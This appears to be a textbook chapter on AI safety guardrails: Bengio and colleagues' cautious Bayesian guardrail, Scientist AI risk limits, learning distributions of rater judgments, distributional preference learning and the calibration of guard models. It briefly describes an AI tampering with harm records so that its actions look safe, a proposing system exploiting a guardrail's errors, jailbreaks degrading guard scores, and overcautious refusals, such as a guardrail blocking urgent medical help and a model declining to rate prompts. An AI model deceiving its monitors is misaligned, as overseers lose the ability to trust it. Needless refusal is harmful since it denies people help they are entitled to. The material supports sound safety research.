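The risks discussed so far have been known numbers, but in practice the same action has different chances of harm under different theories about the world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how a guardrail, a check that can reject an AI system's proposed actions, could limit the true chance of harm when it is unclear which theory is true.

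They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the predictions could drown out the right member if the others see no danger. The highest prediction, by contrast, can't be lower than the right member's. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the method also takes account of how well each one fits the evidence:

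1. Give each theory a starting weight, and update the weights as evidence arrives. Theories that predicted the evidence well gain weight.
2. Rank the theories by weight. Keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Ask each remaining theory how likely the proposed action is to cause harm, and take the highest answer.
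4. Reject the action if that answer exceeds a limit, C.

Here is an example with three theories and invented numbers:

| Theory | Weight | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Y | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Z | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The weighted average is 0.042, so a guardrail that used the average with a limit of 0.1 would allow the action. If α is 0.04, theory Z stays in because its weight of 0.05 is above the minimum of 0.04. The highest prediction is then 0.60, and the cautious guardrail rejects the action. If α is 0.1, Z drops out, the highest remaining prediction is 0.02, and the cautious guardrail allows the action.

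The guarantee depends on choosing α small enough. Let P be the true theory's starting weight and δ the chance of failure the developer accepts. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ × P, however long the system runs. This holds because the true theory generates the evidence, so evidence that counts heavily against it is rare. The combined weight in step 2 can't exceed 1, so if α is less than δ × P, the true theory stays on the list. The highest prediction is then at least as high as the true chance of harm.

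Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for evidence that consists of independent samples from a process that never changes. It uses only the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted chance of harm. In the table, that theory is Z (0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03). After enough evidence, the true chance of harm is no higher than that theory's prediction. The proof doesn't establish how much evidence is enough, and they call the assumption about samples unrealistic.

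Both guarantees require the true theory to be among the candidates from the start. They also assume exact weights, which no computer could calculate for a realistic set of theories about the world. The researchers propose training a neural network to estimate the weights. They list the effect of its errors as an unsolved problem, because the system that proposes actions might learn to exploit those errors.

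### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. An agent sees ten yes-or-no features of each arm but doesn't know which features pay. Each pull pays one unit for every paying feature, plus or minus random noise, so the agent learns which arms are best as it plays. If a payout exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends in a "death". Otherwise the episode ends after 25 pulls or when the guardrail rejects every arm. The best-paying arms are the most likely to make the machine explode, so the agent's reward conflicts with its safety.

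The researchers averaged deaths and reward over 10,000 episodes at several values of the rejection limit C. For comparison, they included one guardrail that used the true chance of an explosion, which was not available to the others.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of harm (cheating) | Near zero at low C, frequent at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Weighted average of theories | Zero at low C, frequent at higher C | Generally lower than with the true chance |
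| Cautious, α close to 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every action |
| Cautious, α close to 1 | Frequent, because it rarely rejects | Higher up to a point, then falls as early deaths cut episodes short |

Even perfect knowledge didn't prevent deaths at C = 0.1, because the limit applied to each pull. An agent that took a 10% risk on all 25 pulls would die in about 93% of episodes.

With α in the middle of its range, the cautious guardrail performed much like the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The simulation therefore shows how α trades safety against usefulness, but not that the cautious guardrail makes that trade better than the weighted average. The formal guarantee also requires an α so low that the guardrail rejects nearly everything. There are 1,024 possible combinations of rewarded features, each with the same starting weight, so a 95% guarantee needs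 an α below about 0.00005.

With a large α, the guardrail still overestimated the danger more often than the theory guaranteed. But when an action's true chance of harm was 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger. The overestimates came from less dangerous actions, so testing such a system only on its overall record can hide errors on the more dangerous actions, where they matter most.

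### When the safety goal itself is ambiguous

A safety goal can also have different meanings under different theories. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers proposed Scientist AI, a system that would predict and explain events without pursuing goals of its own, and could serve as a guardrail for systems that do. It would block an action if the action is harmful under even one reasonable reading of the safety goal.

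The goal "don't help anyone steal a car" could forbid only instructions for a theft, or anything that a thief could use. A general overview of how thieves get into cars would be allowed on the first reading but not on the second, so the guardrail would block it. This protects against choosing too lenient a reading, but it makes the strictest one decisive, much like giving each rater a veto ("Whose judgment should decide when people disagree?"). A developer therefore has to specify which readings are reasonable. The committee method does this with α, which removes theories with too little weight.

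### Limits for one answer and for a whole deployment

A guardrail that checks answers one at a time can miss a danger spread over many of them. A predictor might slightly understate the risk of each of 1,000 answers that together explain how to build a weapon. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the Scientist AI idea with two separate limits.

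The limit for a single query caps how much answering may raise the predicted odds of harm, compared with withholding the answer. If the increase exceeds this limit, the system returns "no prediction", which can trigger a safe fallback. The limit for the whole deployment applies to the predictor itself, which counts as dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harmful event by more than that limit.

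Suppose a company accepts a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 per answer and 1% for the whole deployment. About 100 answers at the per-answer limit would reach the deployment limit. The company would have to lower the per-answer limit, cap the number of risky answers, or show that few answers come near the per-answer limit.

According to the main theorem in the 2026 paper, training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous predictor if certain assumptions hold. One is that training rewards the predictor only for how well it explains a fixed set of data, never for the effects of its answers. Another is that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce, because causing the harm would take many coordinated underestimates. The data must also distinguish facts from things people have claimed. The paper specifies what software for this would have to do but does not provide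 the software.

The assumption about rarity is plausible for an elaborate plot and weakest for a harm that one wrong answer could cause, such as an answer that supplies the missing step in making a nerve agent. Bengio and colleagues limit the theorem to harms that couldn't easily happen by chance. They also exclude human misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. So the theorem doesn't cover a chatbot that honestly but repeatedly misjudges a 1-in-10,000 risk, as in the table of accumulated risks, and it can't help with a danger that the data don't reveal.

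### When caution blocks everything

There may always be a theory that fits the evidence and predicts disaster. For example, a theory could agree with the true one about everything so far but predict that the next answer will cause a catastrophe. Past evidence can't count against it relative to the true theory, because both predicted that evidence equally well. If it started with at least as much weight as the true theory, any α small enough to guarantee keeping the true theory would keep this one too. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem in the 2024 paper and suggest that a human mentor could show the system which actions are harmless.

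This persistence also has a benefit. An AI system might learn to tamper with the records of harm so that its actions look safe. Until the first tampering, the theories "harm has occurred" and "the records show harm" fit the evidence equally well. A guardrail with a small enough α is likely to keep both, so it can block that first attempt if tampering is harmful under the "harm has occurred" theory. A developer who raises α to avoid paralysis loses some of this protection.

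Refusing can also be the more dangerous choice. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do because a child has swallowed some tablets. Under the plausible theories, the risk of serious harm is 1% to 3% if the chatbot answers and 5% if it refuses (invented figures). A guardrail that rejects every action whose risk could exceed 2% would block the answer and leave the child at greater risk. This problem couldn't arise in the slot-machine test, because an agent that rejected every arm lost only reward.

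Lee-Stronach proves a general version of the objection. Suppose a rule judges every act without regard to the alternatives, and forbids some acts that only risk breaking a ban. In some cases it will forbid an act that could turn out better than the only alternative and couldn't turn out worse. In his example, one drug is too dangerous for the rule to allow but might save the patient, and the only other drug is certain to kill her.

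The remedy is to compare the options, as the 2026 guardrail does when it measures the risk of answering against the risk of withholding the answer. The form of the comparison still matters, because a limit on the odds of harm permits the largest increases in risk when the situation is already dangerous. If the limit allows the odds to double, the risk may rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, or from 10% to about 18%.

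### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Martin Smith uses an example to show that a developer can't express a ban by giving the forbidden harm infinite severity in the expected-harm formula. Three drugs cure a fatal disease, but the first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second a 1% chance, and the third a minute chance. Multiplying infinity by any of these chances gives infinity, so the formula treats the drugs as equally bad.

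If we ranked options by their risk of death and used lesser harms only to break ties, we would choose the safest drug. But any difference in the risk of death, however small, would override every other concern. We couldn't justify driving to the pharmacy, however many headaches the trip would relieve, because driving carries a small risk of death. Giving a harm a very large but finite severity causes a similar problem, because even a tiny chance of it can dominate the calculation. In the puzzle known as Pascal's Mugging, a stranger exploits this by promising or threatening something enormous. A user could do the same to a chatbot that minimised expected harm by inventing a big enough catastrophe.

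Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that ignoring sufficiently improbable outcomes would solve both Pascal's Mugging and the absolutists' problem with risk. Lee-Stronach suggests choosing the probability cut-off that would lead to the best results if people followed it as a rule, given the stakes, the quality of the evidence and the time available. A chatbot's rule would have to take account of all the answers it will give, or it would approve each small risk separately, however large the total. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that theories have implausible consequences whether they let tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes dominate ("reckless" theories) or avoid this ("timid" theories).

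The cautious guardrail of 2024 avoids domination by treating harm as something that either happens or doesn't, so a user can't make a threat count for more by increasing the number of victims. But the guardrail also treats a car theft and a mass poisoning alike, unless the developer sets a separate limit on the probability of each. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100 for the theft and 1 in 100 million for the poisoning. If a wrong refusal is equally bad in both cases, those limits imply that the poisoning is about a million times as bad as the theft. An absolute ban was meant to make such figures unnecessary.

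## How can a system learn the range of human judgments?

People would disagree about whether a mass poisoning is a million times as bad as a car theft, as they do about many judgments of harm. Distributional label modelling doesn't settle such disagreements. It trains a system to predict them, so that a developer can estimate how 100 people would judge a new request without asking them. The training takes four steps:

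1. Several raters judge each item in a training set.
2. The developer records the share of raters who chose each answer.
3. The model reads an item and outputs a probability for each answer.
4. A formula called a loss function measures how far the output is from the recorded shares, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

### Majority labels and soft labels

The usual loss function is cross-entropy. If a share p of raters call an item harmful and the model outputs q, the loss is

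−p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

Suppose 60 of 100 raters call an item harmful. A soft label sets p to 0.6, while a majority label sets it to 1, the same value as if all 100 had agreed.

| Model's output (q) | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 0.7 | 0.696 | 0.357 |
| 0.9 | 0.984 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.010 |

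The soft-label loss is lowest at q = 0.6. Its slope is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is negative below 0.6, zero at 0.6 and positive above it. The majority-label loss keeps falling as q approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty even though the raters disagree.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) splits the soft-label loss into two parts. The first is the entropy of the votes, which measures how evenly they divide. No model can reduce it, and for an item with a 60/40 split it is 0.673. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between the votes and the prediction and is zero only when the two are equal.

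A model trained on majority labels may still give intermediate outputs, because it sees many similar items whose labels differ. If 60% of people see harm in each item and five raters judge each one, the majority will say "harmful" for about 68% of the items. A model that can't tell the items apart will learn to output about 0.68. With 101 raters per item, it will learn to output about 0.98. Adding raters before taking a majority vote therefore makes the model's output a worse estimate of how many people see harm.

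Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on sentence pairs, polite and impolite emails, and photographs. Soft labels reduced the KL divergence on all three, without a significant loss of accuracy in predicting the majority's answer. The reported average reduction is 32%, but the reductions calculated from the paper's figures for each dataset are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%.

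Label smoothing is a cheaper alternative. For every item, it takes the majority label and spreads a fixed share of the probability, such as 30%, evenly across all the answers. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) tested whether this could replace real votes, using 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 votes each. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement was 0.64 with soft labels. With smoothing it was at most 0.49, about the same as with plain majority labels. Smoothing makes a model less confident about every item, so it doesn't help the model identify the disputed ones.

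Soft labels help less when people have little to disagree about. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found that they added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy on ambiguous images, and less on ordinary handwritten digits. A developer whose safety data consist mostly of extreme requests may therefore gain little from soft labels.

### How many raters does each item need?

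A soft label is only an estimate of what a larger population would say. If a true share p of people see harm and n randomly chosen raters vote, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true share of 0.4:

| Raters | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.05 |

If 40% of people would call an item harmful, a soft label based on five raters will match that share only 35% of the time. Most of the five will say "harmful" 32% of the time, and all five will say "harmless" 8% of the time. Soft-label training treats whichever result it gets as the correct answer. The model can still be more accurate than its labels, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out over many similar items.

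Kohli measured how far this goes on the 990 chatbot conversations in DICES, the safety dataset described earlier. The table shows how much of the improvement from majority labels to 58-rater soft labels remained when the training labels came from fewer raters:

| Raters per conversation | Improvement in matching the distribution | Improvement in finding disputed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 62% |
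| 5 | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 97% | 90% |

A few votes are usually enough to show which answer leads, but telling a 60/40 split from an 80/20 one takes more votes. A developer who wants to send disputed requests to a human reviewer therefore needs more raters than one who wants roughly accurate shares. The percentages may be too optimistic for small panels, because Kohli used every rater's votes on a separate set of conversations to decide when to stop training.

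Other studies have arrived at similar numbers. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) concludes that 20 raters per item are enough to estimate reasonably reliably how polarised groups of raters are. Developers also need many raters for testing. In the simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), a test set of 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item to show a significant difference between two models' average errors, well above the usual three to five.

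When votes are scarce, it may also help to show them to the model one at a time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained image classifiers on a different rater's vote on each pass through the data. With ten votes per photograph, the loss against the full set of votes was 0.537, compared with 0.579 for a fixed soft label. With all the votes, the two methods did about equally well. A fixed label may make the sampling error easier to memorise. Each comparison with few votes used only five pairs of training runs.

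Adding more raters doesn't remove mistakes that many of them make. In an earlier example, careless votes made a 70% majority look like 60%. A thousand equally careless raters would give a very precise estimate of that 60%, and the model would still minimize its loss by predicting 0.6.

### One output for each rater

A soft label also discards who cast each vote. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept that information when they trained a model to detect hate speech. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each judged by about three of 18 raters. A shared language model converts each post into a list of numbers, and a small separate layer for each rater converts that list into the rater's predicted vote. Training compares the predictions only with the votes that raters cast, but the finished model predicts all 18 votes for any post.

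Davani and colleagues took the majority of the 18 predictions and compared it with the raters' actual majority. The F1 score was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. The new model scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms: 59% of the posts it flagged were hateful, compared with 50% for the majority-label model. But it found only 60% of the hateful posts, while the majority-label model found 69%, so a platform that considers missed hate speech the worse error might prefer the majority-label model.

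The spread of the predicted votes tracked real disagreement better than the older model's confidence did, which is the clearer advantage. A developer can also apply any aggregation rule to the predicted votes and change the rule later without retraining the model.

Modelling each rater separately works less well for raters who have judged few items. On a set of Reddit posts labelled for six emotions, the model with a separate output for each rater beat the majority-label model on only two emotions. After the researchers removed the 29 raters, out of 82, who had each labelled fewer than 1,000 posts, it won on four, though the two models' results overlapped. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who tend to agree and models each group, which used fewer resources and worked better than modelling every rater separately.

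### Do traits help to predict a person's judgment?

A model with one output per rater has no output for people who didn't rate its training data. Developers might hope to predict those people's judgments from demographic traits, for example by asking a language model to answer as a 40-year-old woman with a college degree.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this on five rating tasks, including the 350 DICES conversations. They trained Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, to predict individual ratings from the text alone, from the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an ID number for the rater. For raters whose other ratings were in the training data, these traits helped somewhat, ID numbers helped much more, and adding traits to the ID number made no substantial difference. For new raters, both traits and ID numbers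 gave at most a negligible improvement over the text alone.

The gains from traits came mainly from raters whose combination of traits was unique. If only one rater is an Asian woman over 60 with a doctorate, that description identifies her as well as an ID number does. The model had mostly learned to recognise individuals and had learned little about how women or graduates judge harm.

All the raters lived in the United States, and the researchers had data on only four traits. They also note that Fleisig and colleagues found the opposite in 2023, when traits improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse. Still, the researchers' own result fits *PLURIHARMS*, where traits explained little of the variation in ratings. Prompting a model to answer on behalf of a demographic group is a poor substitute for asking members of the group.

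### Learning from a person's own ratings

A developer can also put some of a person's past ratings in a language model's prompt. Li and colleagues tried this on *PLURIHARMS*, using 100 of the 150 prompts as examples and the other 50 as the test. The errors are on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What GPT-4.1 received with the new prompt | Average error |
|---|---|
| No examples | 0.263 |
| 100 examples with everyone's average ratings | 0.254 |
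| A written profile of the person's values | 0.233 |
| 100 examples with the person's own ratings | 0.196 |

The improvement from average ratings is within the margin of error, which is about 0.01 for each figure. Averages can't help much because raters disagree. If half of them give a prompt 20 out of 100 and the other half give it 80, any single prediction between those numbers will be wrong by 30 points on average, however much information the model has about the group. The model can only do better by making different predictions for different people.

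GPT-4.1 wrote the value profiles from the same 100 ratings. People can read and correct a profile more easily than a list of ratings. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that such profiles keep at least 70% of the useful information in a person's examples and contain more of it than demographic traits do. On *PLURIHARMS*, though, the profile gave less than half the improvement that the ratings did.

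Guard models did worse. WildGuard's error was 0.364 even when measured using its probabilities, which were closer to people's ratings than its yes-or-no labels were. The error of SafetyAnalyst, the system that lists consequences, fell from 0.361 to 0.311 when Li and colleagues fitted its weights to each person instead of to the average ratings. Claude Opus 4 refused to rate about 15% of the prompts, although its error on the rest was close to GPT-4.1's.

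Even the best predictions are off by about 20 points on the 100-point scale. GPT-5, a newer model, performed about the same as GPT-4.1 (0.195 against 0.196). Some of the remaining error may come from people rating inconsistently, which no model could predict. The method also requires each person to rate 100 prompts, which few users would do before they start using a chatbot.

### A competition to predict disagreement

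Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of competitions in which teams predict how raters will differ. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe the third one, which 15 teams entered. It used four datasets, none of them about harm:

| What raters judged | Items | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply on social media is ironic (yes or no, in nine languages) | 18,778 | 506 |
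| How sarcastic a reply is (1 to 6) | 7,036 | 872 |
| How close two questions are in meaning (−5 to 5) | 500 | 4 |
| Whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 500 | 4 |

In the first task, teams predicted the distribution of answers for each item. In the second, they predicted each rater's answer. Opt-ICL, the system that Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, describe, won both tasks overall, and a team called DeMeVa came second in both. On the two large datasets they scored as follows, with lower numbers being better:

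| | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | Most common answer or distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony: distance from the raters' distribution | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.518 |
| Irony: wrong predictions of individual answers | 28.9% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| Sarcasm: distance from the raters' distribution | 0.746 | 0.792 | 1.170 |
| Sarcasm: error on individual ratings, as a share of the scale | 15.6% | 17.2% | 23.9% |

The last column is a baseline that predicts the same thing for every item. The winner beats it by a wide margin on sarcasm but a small one on individual judgments of irony. A third team, twinhter, did best on the two small datasets by training a smaller language model on pairs of a text and a rater.

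Opt-ICL is based on Gemma 3 12B, a language model from Google. Sorensen and Choi trained it first on more than 40 datasets in which answers vary, then on the competition's own data. To predict a rater's answer, they filled the prompt with as many of that person's past ratings as would fit, about 16 for irony and 29 for sarcasm. When they left only one past rating in the prompt, the distance for sarcasm rose from 0.746 to 0.851. Removing the rater's demographic details raised it only to 0.751.

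The second-place entries described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) used no extra training. The team gave GPT-4o ten of a rater's past answers and asked it to predict that rater's next one. The soft label was the share of raters predicted to give each answer, so if GPT-4o predicted "ironic" for three of five raters, the soft label for "ironic" was 0.6.

Ignatev and colleagues noticed that their models often predicted unanimity when the raters had disagreed. This may be partly because their method counts only the best guess for each rater. If each of five raters has a 60% chance of answering "ironic", the best guess for all five is "ironic", and the count gives a soft label of 1.0. Opt-ICL avoids this on the irony data by averaging the raters' probabilities, which would give 0.6 in this example.

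The top three systems all built their distributions from predictions of how individual raters would vote. This is good evidence that past ratings are useful, but the competition also favoured the approach. Every rater in the test had appeared in the training data, so no team had to predict the ratings of someone new. The correct distribution for an irony item also came from only about five known people. Suppose 40% of the population would call a reply ironic, and a system predicts exactly that. Its average distance from the votes of five random raters would still be about 0.33, because of sampling error alone. A system that knows which five people voted can do better, but predicting those particular votes doesn't help a developer who wants to know what the public thinks.

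### What a single preference score leaves out

Developers also train chatbots on comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers and picks the better one. A reward model learns a score u for each answer, such that

chance that raters prefer a to b = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Training then steers the chatbot towards answers with high scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what the score represents when raters differ. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is.

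They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the scores rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, regardless of how much each preference matters.

Their example is a chatbot for college applicants that could mention the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of raters have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant has an average value of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But the answer that mentions it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model gives it the lower score. The reward model could likewise favor an answer that slightly pleases most people and badly hurts a few.

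In distributional preference learning, the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version outputs an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and calculates the chance that raters prefer a to b as

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. An answer that raters judge inconsistently gets a large σ, even if the model has plenty of data about it.

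Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on comparisons that Anthropic had collected. In half of them, raters chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers mixed the halves and gave the model no labels to distinguish them. They then measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the text of the answers explains. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the mixture. The low r² for the mixture shows that some information is missing from the data, but it doesn't identify that information.

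The method can't recover everything a single score loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always identify the answer with the higher average value from anonymous comparisons alone, however many there are. In the Pell Grant example, the comparisons would look the same if low-income students gained 2 units instead of 20, even though mentioning the grant would then do more harm than good. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would have to ask raters how much the answer matters to them.

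The researchers also gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. All the models in this table learned from the mixed data:

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, no extra caution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious ranking | 13.4% | 66.2% |

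Predicting a distribution of scores did not make the model safer until the researchers added a cautious rule for using it. The rule ranks each answer by the score that only 1% of its predicted scores fall below, which comes close to giving the most critical raters a veto. A majority rule could choose a different answer using the same predictions.

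## Can a guard model's score be trusted as a probability?

A majority rule and a cautious rule can both fail if the predictions are wrong. The formulas for thresholds and expected harm also assume that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the request breaks the policy. If only 40% of the requests that a guard model scores at 0.7 break the policy, a threshold of 0.5 will block them all, although answering them all would have caused fewer errors.

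### Measuring the gap

A guard model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own verdict. A score of 0.9 for "unsafe" is an unsafe verdict with a confidence of 0.9, and a score of 0.1 is a safe verdict with the same confidence. To test calibration, researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that match the gold label. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

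ECE = sum over bins of (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here is an example with 1,000 verdicts and invented numbers:

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.97 | 700 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.070 |

The ECE is 9.5%, and researchers usually consider anything above 10% poor. This guard is overconfident, since its accuracy in every bin is lower than its confidence.

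A low ECE doesn't make a guard useful. If one request in 200 is harmful, a guard that scores every request at 0.005 has an ECE of zero but can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Errors can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose a guard gives 100 unsafe verdicts and 100 safe verdicts, all with a confidence of 0.9. If 80 of the unsafe verdicts and all of the safe ones are right, then 90% of the verdicts in the bin are right and its gap is zero, even though the guard is overconfident in its unsafe verdicts.

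### Adjusting scores with a temperature

Most guard models' scores depend on one quantity, the amount d by which the logit for "unsafe" exceeds the logit for "safe". Temperature scaling, the most common way to correct such scores, divides d by a number T before converting it into a probability:

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

With T = 1, this is the same as the formula for guard scores given earlier. A higher T pulls every score towards 0.5:

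| d | Score with T = 1 | Score with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on a set of labelled examples. Scaling never changes the order of the scores or moves a score across 0.5, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions as before. A system with a threshold of 0.9 would block the request in the last row before scaling and answer it afterwards. Because a single T applies to every item, it can't correct a guard that is overconfident about insults and underconfident about fraud.

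### The first broad test of guard models

In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve public benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Several guards, including WildGuard, gave most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence.

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. On a set of prompts from OpenAI, the first version of Meta's Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% and WildGuard had 33.8%. On HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, Llama Guard had 68.1% and WildGuard had 6.3%. Some of the error may come from differences in policy rather than bad estimates. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, so a guard whose policy doesn't cover copyright could apply that policy perfectly and still look badly overconfident.

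Jailbreaks made the scores much less reliable. On prompts disguised with various attacks, the ECE of the six guards that can screen prompts ranged from 34.9% to 69.3%, with a mean of about 51%. (The paper gives 54.0%, which appears to leave out WildGuard.) The average on responses was 20.3%, perhaps because an attack changes the prompt's wording much more than the answer's.

WildGuard had the 34.9% ECE and an F1 score of 92.8. With that F1, at most about 13% of its verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than that share. So if both figures are right, most of the ECE came from correct verdicts with too little confidence. A system with a high threshold for blocking could then let through attacks that WildGuard had correctly classified as unsafe.

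Temperature scaling helped only a little. Liu and colleagues chose each guard's temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to the others, as a developer without labelled examples of new traffic would have to do. WildGuard's average error on prompts fell from 14.4% to 14.0%, but MD-Judge's average error on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Liu and colleagues also measured each guard's bias with a blank message and corrected for it. This reduced the error on disguised prompts for five of the six guards, but raised WildGuard's average error on ordinary prompts to 24.1%.

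Some of their comparisons rest on very few examples. WildGuard's ECE on answers to jailbreak prompts varied from 9.2% to 37.3% depending on which chatbot wrote them, but each chatbot supplied only 33 to 69 answers. A perfectly calibrated guard with 64 verdicts spread evenly over eight bins would have an ECE of about 11% by chance alone.

### Guards designed for better scores

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, September 2026) introduced LLaDA-Guard, which calculates its score differently. It hides some of a text's words and estimates how likely those words would be if the text were safe and if it were unsafe. The score depends on which label makes the hidden words more likely. The method is meant to make the guard use the whole text instead of a few alarming words.

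Lek and colleagues revealed prompts to guard models a little at a time. The scores of ordinary guards often jumped from low to nearly certain when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's rose more gradually. They also paired each safe response with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The unsafe prompt raised the share of these responses that WildGuard classified as unsafe by 31 percentage points, compared with 6 points for LLaDA-Guard. A developer who used WildGuard's score to judge a response would therefore partly be measuring the prompt.

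The table shows the ECE of four of the 13 guards they tested on seven datasets:

| Guard | Average | Lowest on any dataset | Highest on any dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.75% | 1.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 2.5% | 26.6% |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 2.1% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% | 26.9% |

LLaDA-Guard was the best calibrated guard on only one of the seven datasets, and its average calibration error is only slightly lower than that of Llama Guard 3, a model from 2024. Its main advantage is that it was not very badly calibrated on any of the datasets. It also had the highest average F1.

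LLaDA-Guard computes its score as if safe and unsafe texts were equally common, so the score will be too high on a service where harmful requests are rare, unless the developer applies Elkan's correction.

Calibration can also fail when the same danger appears in a different format. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested six public guards on three benchmarks made up of records of AI agents' actions and texts that came with their own safety policy. Every guard had an ECE above 30% on at least one benchmark. Qwen3Guard 0.6B, the smallest version of Alibaba's guard, had an ECE of 2% to 9% on ordinary prompts and responses, but 39.5% to 49.2% on these benchmarks. Its F1 was below 10 on two of the three, which suggests that it confidently called nearly everything safe.

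Pham and colleagues retrained this guard on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and a record of an agent's actions. They added a training penalty that applies when the guard's confidence on one version of a case is well above the average probability it gives to the correct label on the other versions. A smaller penalty applies when its confidence is well below that average. Overconfidence gets the larger penalty because a system can send a doubtful case to a human reviewer, while a confident mistake gets no review.

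| Version of the guard | Agent records | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 49.2% | 41.4% | 39.5% |
| Retrained, without the confidence penalty | 26.4% | 38.1% | 25.4% |
| Retrained, with temperature scaling instead | 22.4% | 20.7% | 12.3% |
| Retrained, with the confidence penalty (UniGuard) | 7.9% | 10.0% | 5.9% |

The last two columns are benchmarks with supplied policies. UniGuard's F1 on the three benchmarks was between 65 and 75, so it still made many mistakes, but its confidence predicted its error rate much better.

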